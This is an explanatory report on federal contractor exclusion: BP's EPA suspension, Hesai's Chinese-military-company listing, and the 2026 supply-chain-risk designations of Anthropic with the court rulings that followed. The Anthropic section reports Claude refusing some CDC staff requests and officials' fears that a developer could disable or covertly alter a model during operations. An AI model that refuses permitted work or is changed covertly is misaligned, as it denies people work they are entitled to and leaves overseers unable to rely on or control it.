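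In 2013 the EPA named the subsidiary's Houston headquarters as the violating facility, because the rig had been destroyed. This barred the subsidiary from performing any new federal contract at or from its main office. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, and five other trade groups objected in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2013). They pointed out that the Clean Air Act expressly lets the EPA extend a disqualification to a company's other facilities, while the Clean Water Act does not. They also quoted a 1972 Senate report saying that an unrelated plant of the same company should remain free to bid.

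The trade groups had a strong case on the wording of the statute. If a headquarters counted as a violating facility because its managers make the decisions that lead to a blowout, almost any company's head office would count as one. Congress had made the consequence automatic, but the EPA still had to decide what the conviction attached to. A law that automatically penalized an AI developer for a failed safety test would raise the same difficulty unless it specified whether the penalty fell on the model, the team or the company.

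### BP's lawsuit

BP sued the EPA in a federal court in Houston in August 2013, challenging the suspension and the disqualification separately. In its complaint, quoted by HuffPost, BP called the suspension "punitive, arbitrary, capricious, and an abuse of EPA's discretion." According to Fuels Market News, BP also argued that the government had kept buying its fuel and selling it oil leases for more than two and a half years after the accident.

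That delay is awkward for the EPA, because an agency can suspend a company only when it needs to act immediately. The suspension came hours before an auction of drilling rights in the Gulf, and Jeanne Pascal, a lawyer who led the EPA's work on BP until 2010, told ProPublica she thought its purpose was to stop BP from winning any. Another possible explanation is that the criminal charges were new.

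BP's supporters had a stronger case against extending the ban to its affiliates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted the EPA's decision as resting on the "sole consideration" that BP controlled them. The EPA had not argued, for example, that BP would use its Singapore subsidiary to get around the ban. It had also acknowledged letting BP keep doing business with the government after earlier convictions of BP affiliates. The UK Government worried that companies would hesitate to plead guilty and pay for repairs if an agency then used the plea against them and gave them no credit for the repairs.

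The Justice Department replied in January 2014 that, given BP's history, the EPA could reasonably find the company's "latest round of plans and promises" insufficient. BP dropped the case two months later when it reached an agreement with the EPA, so no judge settled the matter, and it remained unclear how far an agency may extend a suspension through a worldwide corporate group. Knauth (2014) reported in *BP Contracting Ban Reinforces Debarment Misconceptions* that some specialists feared the episode would encourage people to see exclusion as punishment.

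### Military fuel and offshore leases

BP had been the military's largest fuel supplier. CNNMoney put its share at nearly 12% of purchases in fiscal 2009, with 26 contracts worth $2.2 billion. After the ban, BP's federal awards fell from $2.51 billion in fiscal 2012 to minus $654 million in fiscal 2013, according to Salant and Miller (2014), *BP Is Biggest Loser Among U.S. Government Contractors*. The 2013 figure is negative because the data count money agencies have promised, and agencies cancelled $685 million of planned orders while giving BP only $31 million of new ones.

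Three of BP's military fuel contracts, originally worth $2.15 billion together, expired without an extension. The Pentagon bought from other suppliers, and Refinery Associates, a Texas company, became its largest fuel supplier in fiscal 2013 with $1.34 billion in contracts. BP had been the largest supplier two years earlier, with sales of almost exactly the same amount.

Officials used exceptions to the suspension. On 7 December 2012, nine days after it began, the director of the Defense Logistics Agency allowed purchases from Air BP, the group's aviation fuel business, at commercial airports where it was the only provider. In August 2013 the agency's *Compelling Reasons Determination Request* proposed a three-year contract with Air BP, worth about $17.4 million, for an airport in Romania that American military aircraft used. Air BP had made the only offer, and the agency knew of no other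 provider of the military's jet fuel in Romania or Bulgaria.

The earlier exception let the military buy fuel there without a contract, but at 25 cents more per gallon and with no assured supply. So the reasons for the new exception included saving money as well as keeping aircraft flying. The director approved it in the Defense Logistics Agency's *Compelling Reasons Determination for the Award of an Into-Plane Fuel Contract* (2013). It is less certain that anyone signed the contract, because Orzeck (2014), in *BP Wins First DOD Contract After Deepwater Sanctions End*, described a $42.8 million gas contract of June 2014 as BP's first from the Pentagon since the sanctions.

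During the suspension, BP could bid for new offshore leases but not win them. It kept its existing leases, which covered more than 700 blocks in the Gulf. The Center for Progressive Reform quoted its chief executive as saying of the ban that "this is not distracting us from what we do". The agreement with the EPA came six days before the next big auction, in which BP made 24 apparent high bids worth $41.6 million, according to Sweetcrude Reports (2014).

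### Whether a supplier can be too important to exclude

Before November 2012, many people following the case thought the government needed BP too much to exclude it. The watchdog group POGO had long called BP "too big to suspend or debar", and wrote that the EPA backed away from excluding it in 2009 under pressure from the Pentagon. Pascal told ProPublica that the EPA routinely debarred companies with such convictions and had treated BP differently because of the Defense Department's "extreme need" for it. Large contractors in general seemed safe from exclusion. The law firm McGlinchey counted only four of the top 100 that had ever been suspended, although the 100 had paid more than $25 billion in total penalties over fifteen years.

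The suspension showed that BP was important but replaceable. Ten companies had responded when the Pentagon advertised the $782 million fuel contract in 2012, and fuel made to a military specification is much the same whoever refines it. At the Romanian airport, BP had no rival, and the exclusion did not hold. The claim that an indispensable supplier cannot be excluded is therefore roughly right, but far fewer suppliers are indispensable than their size suggests. Some of the delay arose because the Pentagon's fear of losing BP apparently held the EPA back for years before anyone tested whether that fear was justified.

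Boeing is a harder case because the Air Force had only two suppliers for its larger military launches and could not easily do without either. In July 2003 it suspended three of Boeing's rocket-launch units after finding that Boeing had obtained documents belonging to Lockheed Martin, the other supplier. The Air Force moved some launches to Lockheed, but it also waived the suspension for particular contracts before lifting it in March 2005.

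### The agreement of March 2014

BP and the EPA ended the dispute on 13 March 2014. EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) lifted the suspension and the disqualifications, including those left over from Alaska and Texas, in return for five years of obligations. BP had to:

- hire, at its own expense, an independent auditor acceptable to the EPA, who would report on its compliance every year
- let an ethics monitor, whom the criminal plea had already required, examine all its American businesses
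- follow the recommendations of a process safety monitor, also from the plea, on its drilling
- keep board committees to oversee safety and ethics, and tie senior executives' pay in its American businesses to safety
- report criminal investigations, major civil enforcement actions and credible evidence of fraud.

The parent company guaranteed all of this. A serious breach would be a new ground for exclusion, and would also let the EPA act again on the original convictions. If Interior's offshore safety bureau found BP's performance unacceptable, the EPA could treat that finding as such a breach, so the drilling specialists' opinion could now affect whether BP was excluded.

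Defenders of such agreements say they change a company in ways that a ban alone does not, and BP's case gives them some support. ProPublica reported that, before the blowout, BP had refused the EPA's terms on who would police its progress. After 16 months of exclusion, it accepted an outside auditor. This was partly due to the criminal plea, which had already supplied the monitors. But the plea mainly concerned deepwater drilling, and the EPA used the company's wish for contracts and leases to extend the monitoring to BP's other American businesses.

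BP's conduct after earlier promises is the best reason to doubt the 2014 terms. After a conviction for dumping hazardous waste, its Alaskan subsidiary entered a five-year settlement that expired at the end of 2005. In March 2006, one of the subsidiary's corroded pipelines leaked 200,000 gallons of oil. Public Citizen's *Taxpayers Lose With EPA Decision to Allow BP to Obtain Federal Contracts* (2014) noted that BP was on criminal probation when Deepwater Horizon exploded. The 2014 terms were broader than the earlier ones and had better outside checks, but a company can complete the training, audits and reports they required and still drill carelessly.

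The suspension had excluded BP from awards at every agency at once, but the agreement only made BP eligible to be considered again. It says that it is "not an endorsement" of BP's ethics or safety programmes, and it leaves each contracting officer to decide whether BP is responsible enough for a particular award. The officer could count BP's compliance as one factor in that decision.

### Where three or four firms supply the strongest models

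Frontier AI resembles the launch market more than the fuel market. Three or four firms supply the strongest models, and switching between them is harder than switching jet fuel suppliers because an agency has to test the new model on its own work, adjust the software around it and authorize it to run on government systems. If an official excluded one developer for dishonesty, agencies with simple tasks could probably move to a competitor within months. Agencies that depended on something only that developer's model did well would ask for exceptions. Some of those exceptions would cover the government's most sensitive work, so the exclusion would be weakest where an untrustworthy supplier could do the most harm.

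An official who foresaw this might wait, as the EPA did with BP, or go straight to an agreement with an outside auditor. But BP had reason to keep its promises because the government had already shown it could buy fuel elsewhere. A developer whose government customers had no tested alternative would have less to fear from breaking an agreement. Agencies that want exclusion to remain a real threat therefore need to keep a second developer's model tested and ready, and pay for that before anything goes wrong.

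## Hesai and the Chinese military company list: what a firm is owed before exclusion

Section 1260H of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Congress has since passed separate laws that deny listed companies contracts, grants and loans from several departments, so the Pentagon's finding controls decisions elsewhere in government. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) ruled that the Pentagon had violated the Constitution when it listed the Chinese sensor maker Hesai without first showing the company the unclassified evidence and letting it reply.

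### The list and its consequences

The Secretary of Defense must update the list at least once a year until the end of 2030, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). The Deputy Secretary made the determinations for the June 2026 list, according to the Federal Register notice. The Wire China counted 188 companies on that list, including the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu for the first time.

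To qualify for the list, a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and do commercial business such as manufacturing or exporting. It must also have a military link. Under the original text, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, this could be ownership or control by the Chinese military, or a role as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. A company can be a contributor without making weapons, for example if it knowingly receives government help through technology programmes that military planners started. In December 2024 Congress widened the definition and began requiring the Pentagon to publish its reasons for each listing.

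Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, set out what follows automatically from a listing:

- The Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with the company or with any entity it controls.
- The Department of Homeland Security may not fund contracts, cooperative agreements, grants, loans or loan guarantees for it.
- The Department of Energy may not give it certain grants, contracts, subcontracts or loans.

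The Pentagon's ban took effect on 30 June 2026, and a ban on buying listed companies' products through third parties follows a year later. JD Supra reported that the later ban exempts other companies' products that contain a listed company's components, but The Wire China described it as covering components too. The difference matters to Hesai, whose sensors go into other companies' vehicles.

Officials in the three departments do not reconsider whether the company has military ties, so the finding binds them automatically. It applies to fewer agencies than a debarment, which covers the whole executive branch. A listed company may also still sell to the American public.

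### Hesai's two listings

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances and build a three-dimensional picture of their surroundings. Most go into self-driving fleets and cars with driver assistance.

The Pentagon first listed Hesai on 31 January 2024, and the company sued in May. That summer, WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief* relayed a Financial Times report that government lawyers had concluded they could not win and that the Pentagon would remove the company from the list. In October the Pentagon withdrew the listing but immediately relisted Hesai on additional grounds and with new evidence. Hesai saw the record only after the decision was final.

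A district judge upheld the new listing in 2025. He did not decide whether the Pentagon owed Hesai a chance to reply first, because he thought Hesai had not shown that the lack of one had harmed it. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed him on that issue, without deciding whether Hesai belongs on the list.

### The stigma-plus test

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone, including a company, of liberty or property without due process. A company has no property in a contract it has not won, so it normally has to show that it has lost a liberty. The D.C. Circuit uses a test called stigma-plus, which has two parts:

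1. The government has damaged the company's reputation.
2. The government has also either taken away a legal right, such as the right to compete for some category of government contracts, or attached a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade.

Damage to reputation alone does not trigger a right to due process. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had sent shopkeepers a flyer naming a man among "active shoplifters", and the Supreme Court held that this did not infringe any liberty the Constitution protects. Five years earlier, the Court had ruled for a woman whose name a police chief posted in liquor shops, because the notice also made it illegal to sell her alcohol.

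The government did not dispute the harm to Hesai's reputation, but argued that the company had not named any contract, grant or loan it meant to seek. Garcia replied that the loss of eligibility was itself the injury. He noted that Hesai had not disavowed interest in federal money. He did not decide what would happen if a company did.

The drone maker DJI was on the same list, subject to the same bars, and lost its due process claim four days earlier. *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) explained that DJI's lawyers argued only that the stigma had shut the company out of its trade, and so forfeited the argument that later won Hesai's case. DJI had lost some large customers, but it still led the market, and the court cited testimony that it held 90% of the world's consumer drone sales. A company that sells mainly to the public will rarely be able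 to prove that a government label has ruined it, but it does not need to prove this if a statute attaches a bar to the label.

### Gonzalez and Old Dominion Dairy

Courts once saw government contracts as a privilege, so a company that lost access to them had no claim to a fair procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, that changed in 1964 with *Gonzalez v. Freeman*.

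In January 1960, the Commodity Credit Corporation, a federal agency that sold surplus crops, suspended a trading company by telegram over suspected misuse of inspection certificates. More than two years later, it extended the exclusion to five years in a letter that gave no reasons. Judge Burger (1964), in *Gonzalez v. Freeman*, accepted that nobody has a right to a government contract, but held that officials may not exclude a company arbitrarily. The agency should have published standards, stated specific charges, let the company present evidence and question witnesses, and made findings on the record. Burger relied on statutes, so he did not have to decide the constitutional question.

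He also said that the harm is greatest for a company that depends on government work and cannot replace it, but that even a large company's share price may fall and banks may cut its credit.

*Old Dominion Dairy* (1980) concerned bids rejected without a formal exclusion. The company supplied milk to American bases overseas and had almost no other business. In March 1979 it was the low bidder for contracts in Okinawa and Yokohama. A government analyst had examined its books and concluded that some of its billing showed a lack of integrity. The contracting officer in Okinawa adopted that conclusion on 21 March, and his office sent it to Yokohama the same day. Officials talked to the company repeatedly over the next five days without mentioning it. The Okinawa and Yokohama officers then rejected the company's bids, and the government paid other suppliers about $1.5 million more.

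Old Dominion disputed the analyst's reading of a complicated contract. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products, Inc. v. Secretary of Defense*, Judge Edwards (1980) found that the officers had a reasonable basis for their decision, but ruled against the government because nobody had told the company about the charges. He required officials to notify the company as soon as possible and let it answer in whatever time was available, but not to hold a formal hearing. He thought this would not burden them, since they had already written down the charges and could have sent Old Dominion the same report they sent to Yokohama.

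The ruling came too late to save the two contracts, and the court left them with the other suppliers. Edwards was also on the panel that decided Hesai's case 46 years later.

### De facto debarment

A claim of de facto debarment, or exclusion through repeated refusals, overlaps with stigma-plus but mainly concerns whether an agency has bypassed the ordinary debarment procedure. In *Old Dominion*, Edwards called the claim "not frivolous" in a footnote but declined to decide it because the company had not properly argued it. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless treats the case as one of de facto debarment.

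According to Bloomberg Law's *The Government's Just Not That Into You*, a company can prove de facto debarment by showing either that an agency said it would give the company no more contracts or that the agency's conduct amounts to the same thing. Courts demand strong proof, and one lost award is not enough.

Companies also find it hard to prove that a damaging report has broadly shut them out of government contracts. In 1997, the District of Columbia's inspector general published an audit accusing Trifax, a nursing contractor, of underpaying staff and overcharging the city, without first letting the company comment. A city hospital whose contract the auditors had examined later gave Trifax a new one. In *Trifax Corp. v. District of Columbia*, Judge Tatel (2003) ruled against the company because it had won some contracts and lost others.

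In 2021 the State Department told two of its main contractors to stop using an Afghan firm, ACCL International. The firm said work for them brought in 80% of its revenue. Officials told it only that intelligence indicated it had "contracted with the enemy", and classified the details as Top Secret. The department said it kept no blacklist and that each bureau weighed vetting results for its own programmes. In *Afghan Yar International Construction Company Limited v. US Department of State*, Judge Kollar-Kotelly (2021) refused to block the decision while the case continued, partly because she did not think the firm was likely to prove de facto debarment.

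ACCL relied on the debarment rules and Hesai on the Constitution, so the cases are not directly comparable. Still, Hesai won without naming any contract it had lost, while ACCL failed to get an injunction after losing most of its business. Trifax's case fits the same pattern. A company has a clear claim to be heard when a finding takes effect automatically, but may have none when other officials merely weigh the finding, even if the damage is worse. This gives agencies an unfortunate reason to share suspicions quietly instead of making a formal finding that the company could answer.

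### Urgency and secrecy

Courts had already worked out a procedure for groups that the State Department designates as foreign terrorist organizations, and Garcia applied it to Hesai. Once officials tentatively decide to list a company, they must notify it and disclose the unclassified material they intend to rely on. The company must have a chance to respond, at least in writing, before the decision becomes final.

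The government argued that national security justified listing first and hearing the company later. It warned that a company with advance notice could move assets into new entities or conceal who owned it. That worry is reasonable because the list depends partly on ownership and affiliation, which companies can rearrange. The Supreme Court once let officials seize a yacht without warning, partly because someone with advance notice could have moved, destroyed or hidden it.

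Garcia accepted that officials may sometimes act first, but only if they show a specific need. They had not done so for Hesai, which was publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon was watching it. A privately held company facing its first listing would be a harder case. But the Pentagon's own timetable weakens the general argument that listings are urgent. It announced its new list in February 2026, withdrew it, and published a nearly identical one in June (DLA Piper, 2026).

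The need for secrecy is harder to answer, because a company may receive notice without learning why the Pentagon is listing it. In DJI's case, the Pentagon had blacked out everything but the heading in the section on how the company contributes to China's defence industry. The district judge upheld the listing without reading the classified version. According to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*, the appeals court sent that part of the case back so that he could read the classified version, and left him to decide whether DJI's lawyers could see any of it. Federal law now allows the government to show such evidence to the judge alone. A company that can't see the evidence can do little with its right to reply, so its main protection is a judge who reads the classified record.

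The government also said that Hesai had identified no evidence that would have changed the outcome. Garcia would not assume that a reply would have been useless, especially since Hesai had never been able to answer the new grounds. In a case about another listing, a district judge temporarily barred the Pentagon on 7 August 2026 from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company. Ropes & Gray (2026) reported that the judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. The Pentagon might have caught such errors if it had heard from the company first.

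Even so, the D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's 2024 listing back to the Pentagon without striking it down. It had done the same in the terrorism cases, out of concern for national security. Striking it down would also have achieved little, because the Pentagon had listed Hesai again in June 2026. Hesai won its appeal but was still on the list as of August 2026.

### Why a broader finding needs a fuller hearing

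Courts decide how much process a company is owed by weighing three things: what the company stands to lose, how much the risk of a mistake would fall with better procedure, and how much that procedure would burden the government. When a finding controls more decisions, the company loses more by it and a mistake does more damage. The government also has a weaker objection to the burden, because one hearing replaces several.

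The older cases roughly follow this pattern. Old Dominion, which had lost two contracts, was entitled to notice and a chance to reply informally, whereas the five-year exclusion in *Gonzalez* required witnesses and formal findings. Hesai's case fits the pattern less well. The list affects three departments, yet the court required only a written exchange, probably because of the security context.

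If Congress let a single finding of untrustworthiness bar an AI developer from federal contracts, grants and the public release of its models, the developer would easily meet the stigma-plus test, because it would lose both its eligibility for federal money and most of its private business. DJI could still sell to consumers, so it failed to prove that it had lost its trade. *Debarment and Suspension from Federal Programs* (1995) cites a court's reasoning that a suspended contractor can, in theory, still find work outside government. A developer barred from releasing its models would have far fewer such options, so it could fairly ask for a hearing closer to the one in *Gonzalez*, with witnesses and a chance to contest the test results.

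Such a hearing could take months, and an agency that has just found a dangerous flaw in a model running on its systems cannot wait that long. Burger thought a short suspension during an investigation might be acceptable, and the D.C. Circuit later allowed suspensions of up to a month without giving the firm a chance to respond. Suspending one agency's use of a model for a month is a modest burden on the developer, but if the suspension also stopped public release, the developer could lose customers to competitors before anyone had heard its side.

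## Anthropic, 2025 to 2026: conflicting federal findings about one developer

In 2025 federal officials approved Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, for some of the government's most sensitive work. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense (the administration calls his department the Department of War), found under two separate statutes that the company was a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California struck down one finding in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other a month later. Unlike Hesai, which was contesting a label about its ties to China's military, Anthropic got into trouble over the terms on which it was willing to sell.

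### What officials had approved by August 2025

Judge Rita Lin listed the approvals in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and the government did not dispute them:

- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so that the company could support classified projects.
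- In June 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Pentagon authorized Claude at FedRAMP High and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified data.
- In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- In August 2025 Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to supply Claude Gov, a version for national security users, to all three branches of government.

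Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks a target without a human decision. Officials granted the approvals while both bans were in force. The Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

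The one problem in 2025 arose at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some staff requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the Pentagon and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm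 a mistake could do. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his officials to put the same clause into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other developers as well as Anthropic. By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI in surveillance and weapons, and reporters quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

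Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

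The Pentagon's second grievance concerned a military operation overseas. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reported that press accounts in the court record identify it as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a Pentagon software vendor. The record before Lin did not show what worried the executive. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection.

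### From a social media post to a formal finding

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

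The formal findings came afterwards. On 2 March, the next working day, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also argued that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in military decisions and that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

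Civilian agencies began restricting Anthropic's models before the paperwork was complete. On 27 February the GSA suspended the models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. Part of the Energy Department told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

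These agencies said they were carrying out the President's order. A debarment would have had much the same reach, but it would have come with a stated cause and a right to reply. Lawfare observed at the time that the order had no apparent basis in statute. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

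### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Congress passed the first after a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks through a USB drive. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
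| What conduct counts | Sabotaging, maliciously adding an unwanted function to, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding an unwanted function to, extracting data from, or otherwise manipulating information technology |
| Required findings | In writing: exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Secretary must also explain the alternatives to Congress | The same two findings in writing, plus the class of purchasing actions they allow |
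| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Which contracts it reaches | Pentagon purchases for national security systems, including subcontracts | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Review | An ordinary federal trial court | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and no other court |

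Anthropic had to file two cases on 9 March because the statutes send companies to different courts. On 26 March, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. So for most of 2026, the company was an approved supplier under one order and an excluded one under the other.

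### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one claim, though she dismissed parts of the case against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

Lin began her analysis of section 3252 with the word "adversary". Michael had argued that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin read the statute as covering covert acts and hacking. A Senate committee was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code when Congress wrote it, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A company that openly states its terms and keeps to them is doing something quite different. Lin reasoned that the statute's limits would mean nothing if the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too difficult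 to trust.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any, and his six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the explanation of alternatives that the law requires. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

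Lin thought the stated reasons were a pretext. The Pentagon produced them after Hegseth had announced the result, and then changed them. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what the Pentagon's users type. The government offered no contrary evidence and instead argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Meanwhile, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for sensitive work. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

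For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not contest the second point. For the third, Lin relied on the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited its conduct in the press as one reason its risk had grown.

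The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was harmed only when it rejected the contract clause. Lin was not persuaded, because the two bans had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. She also noted that the government said it feared covert changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, which implied that accepting the clause would not have protected Anthropic.

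Courts give officials more latitude over speech when the government acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this latitude did not apply because ordering private companies to shun Anthropic goes far beyond ending a contract, but she said she would have reached the same result if it had. When she asked at the hearing whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer would not rule it out.

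Her due process ruling followed *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. Anthropic met the stigma-plus test in the same way Hesai had, so the government owed it a chance to reply before acting unless there was real urgency, and she found none. A reply would also have been useful, because the memorandum rested on a mistake about what Anthropic could do to an installed model, and the company could easily have corrected it.

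Hegseth's posted ban on dealings with Anthropic was the easiest issue to decide. The government admitted that no statute allowed the ban and argued that he could not have meant it literally. Lin read it literally because a contractor who saw the post would have had good reason to obey it.

She also ruled against nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury, the State Department and the GSA, because federal law forbids agencies to issue orders they have no legal authority to make. The agencies called their actions "internal IT housekeeping", which would have been a good defense if each had dropped Claude for its own reasons, but they had all said they were following the President. She dismissed this claim against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. Anthropic lost outright only on its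 claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, which she found the company had barely argued.

Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the directives. She left the Pentagon free to end its dealings with Anthropic by lawful means and to buy from any AI company it chooses.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit addressed only the section 4713 designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which it decided 2-1 on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

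The main question was what it means to "manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the word should cover only hostile acts because it appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Katsas gave it its ordinary meaning. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, he read the statute as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which is a deliberate change to how the product works. RedState reported that Katsas accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions" and considered the manipulation a certainty, not merely a risk.

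He found ample support for the Pentagon's concern. Claude had refused requests from government users before, and the argument over the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with an installed model. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply changed versions.

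Anthropic also said that Hegseth had an obvious milder option. Its lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could simply not buy Claude if the model did not suit its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. It also doubted that the harm was great, since investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion, and accepted that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and costly review of Claude's role in each system.

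The point about the clean break is the better of the two. The comparison with an ordinary termination covers only reputation, and termination alone would not have stopped other contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. If that was the worry, the Pentagon could have told its main contractors on particular contracts not to use Anthropic, as Lawfare had suggested when discussing the California case.

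On due process, the majority held that a hearing after the exclusion was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly, told the company promptly and let it contest the decision. On 4 June, about three months after the designation, Anthropic informed the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration. On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from the company and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views.

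### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have read "otherwise manipulate" in the light of the words around it, as courts often do with a catch-all at the end of a list. According to the National Law Review, she thought the phrase covered only subversive or deceptive manipulation, and that the majority had in effect deleted the statute's references to hostile conduct. She concluded that openly building safety restrictions into a product did not fit the definition. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary has her saying that Anthropic did fall within it, evidently a slip.)

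She also worried about other suppliers. MeriTalk quotes her as writing that, under the ruling, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her concern is realistic. The National Law Review analysis points out that a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay could "deny" the government a service, and that any company that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. All the leading AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading an agency head could start the same process against any of them. The statute would still require findings that the action is necessary and that no milder alternative exists, but the D.C. Circuit reviewed those findings deferentially.

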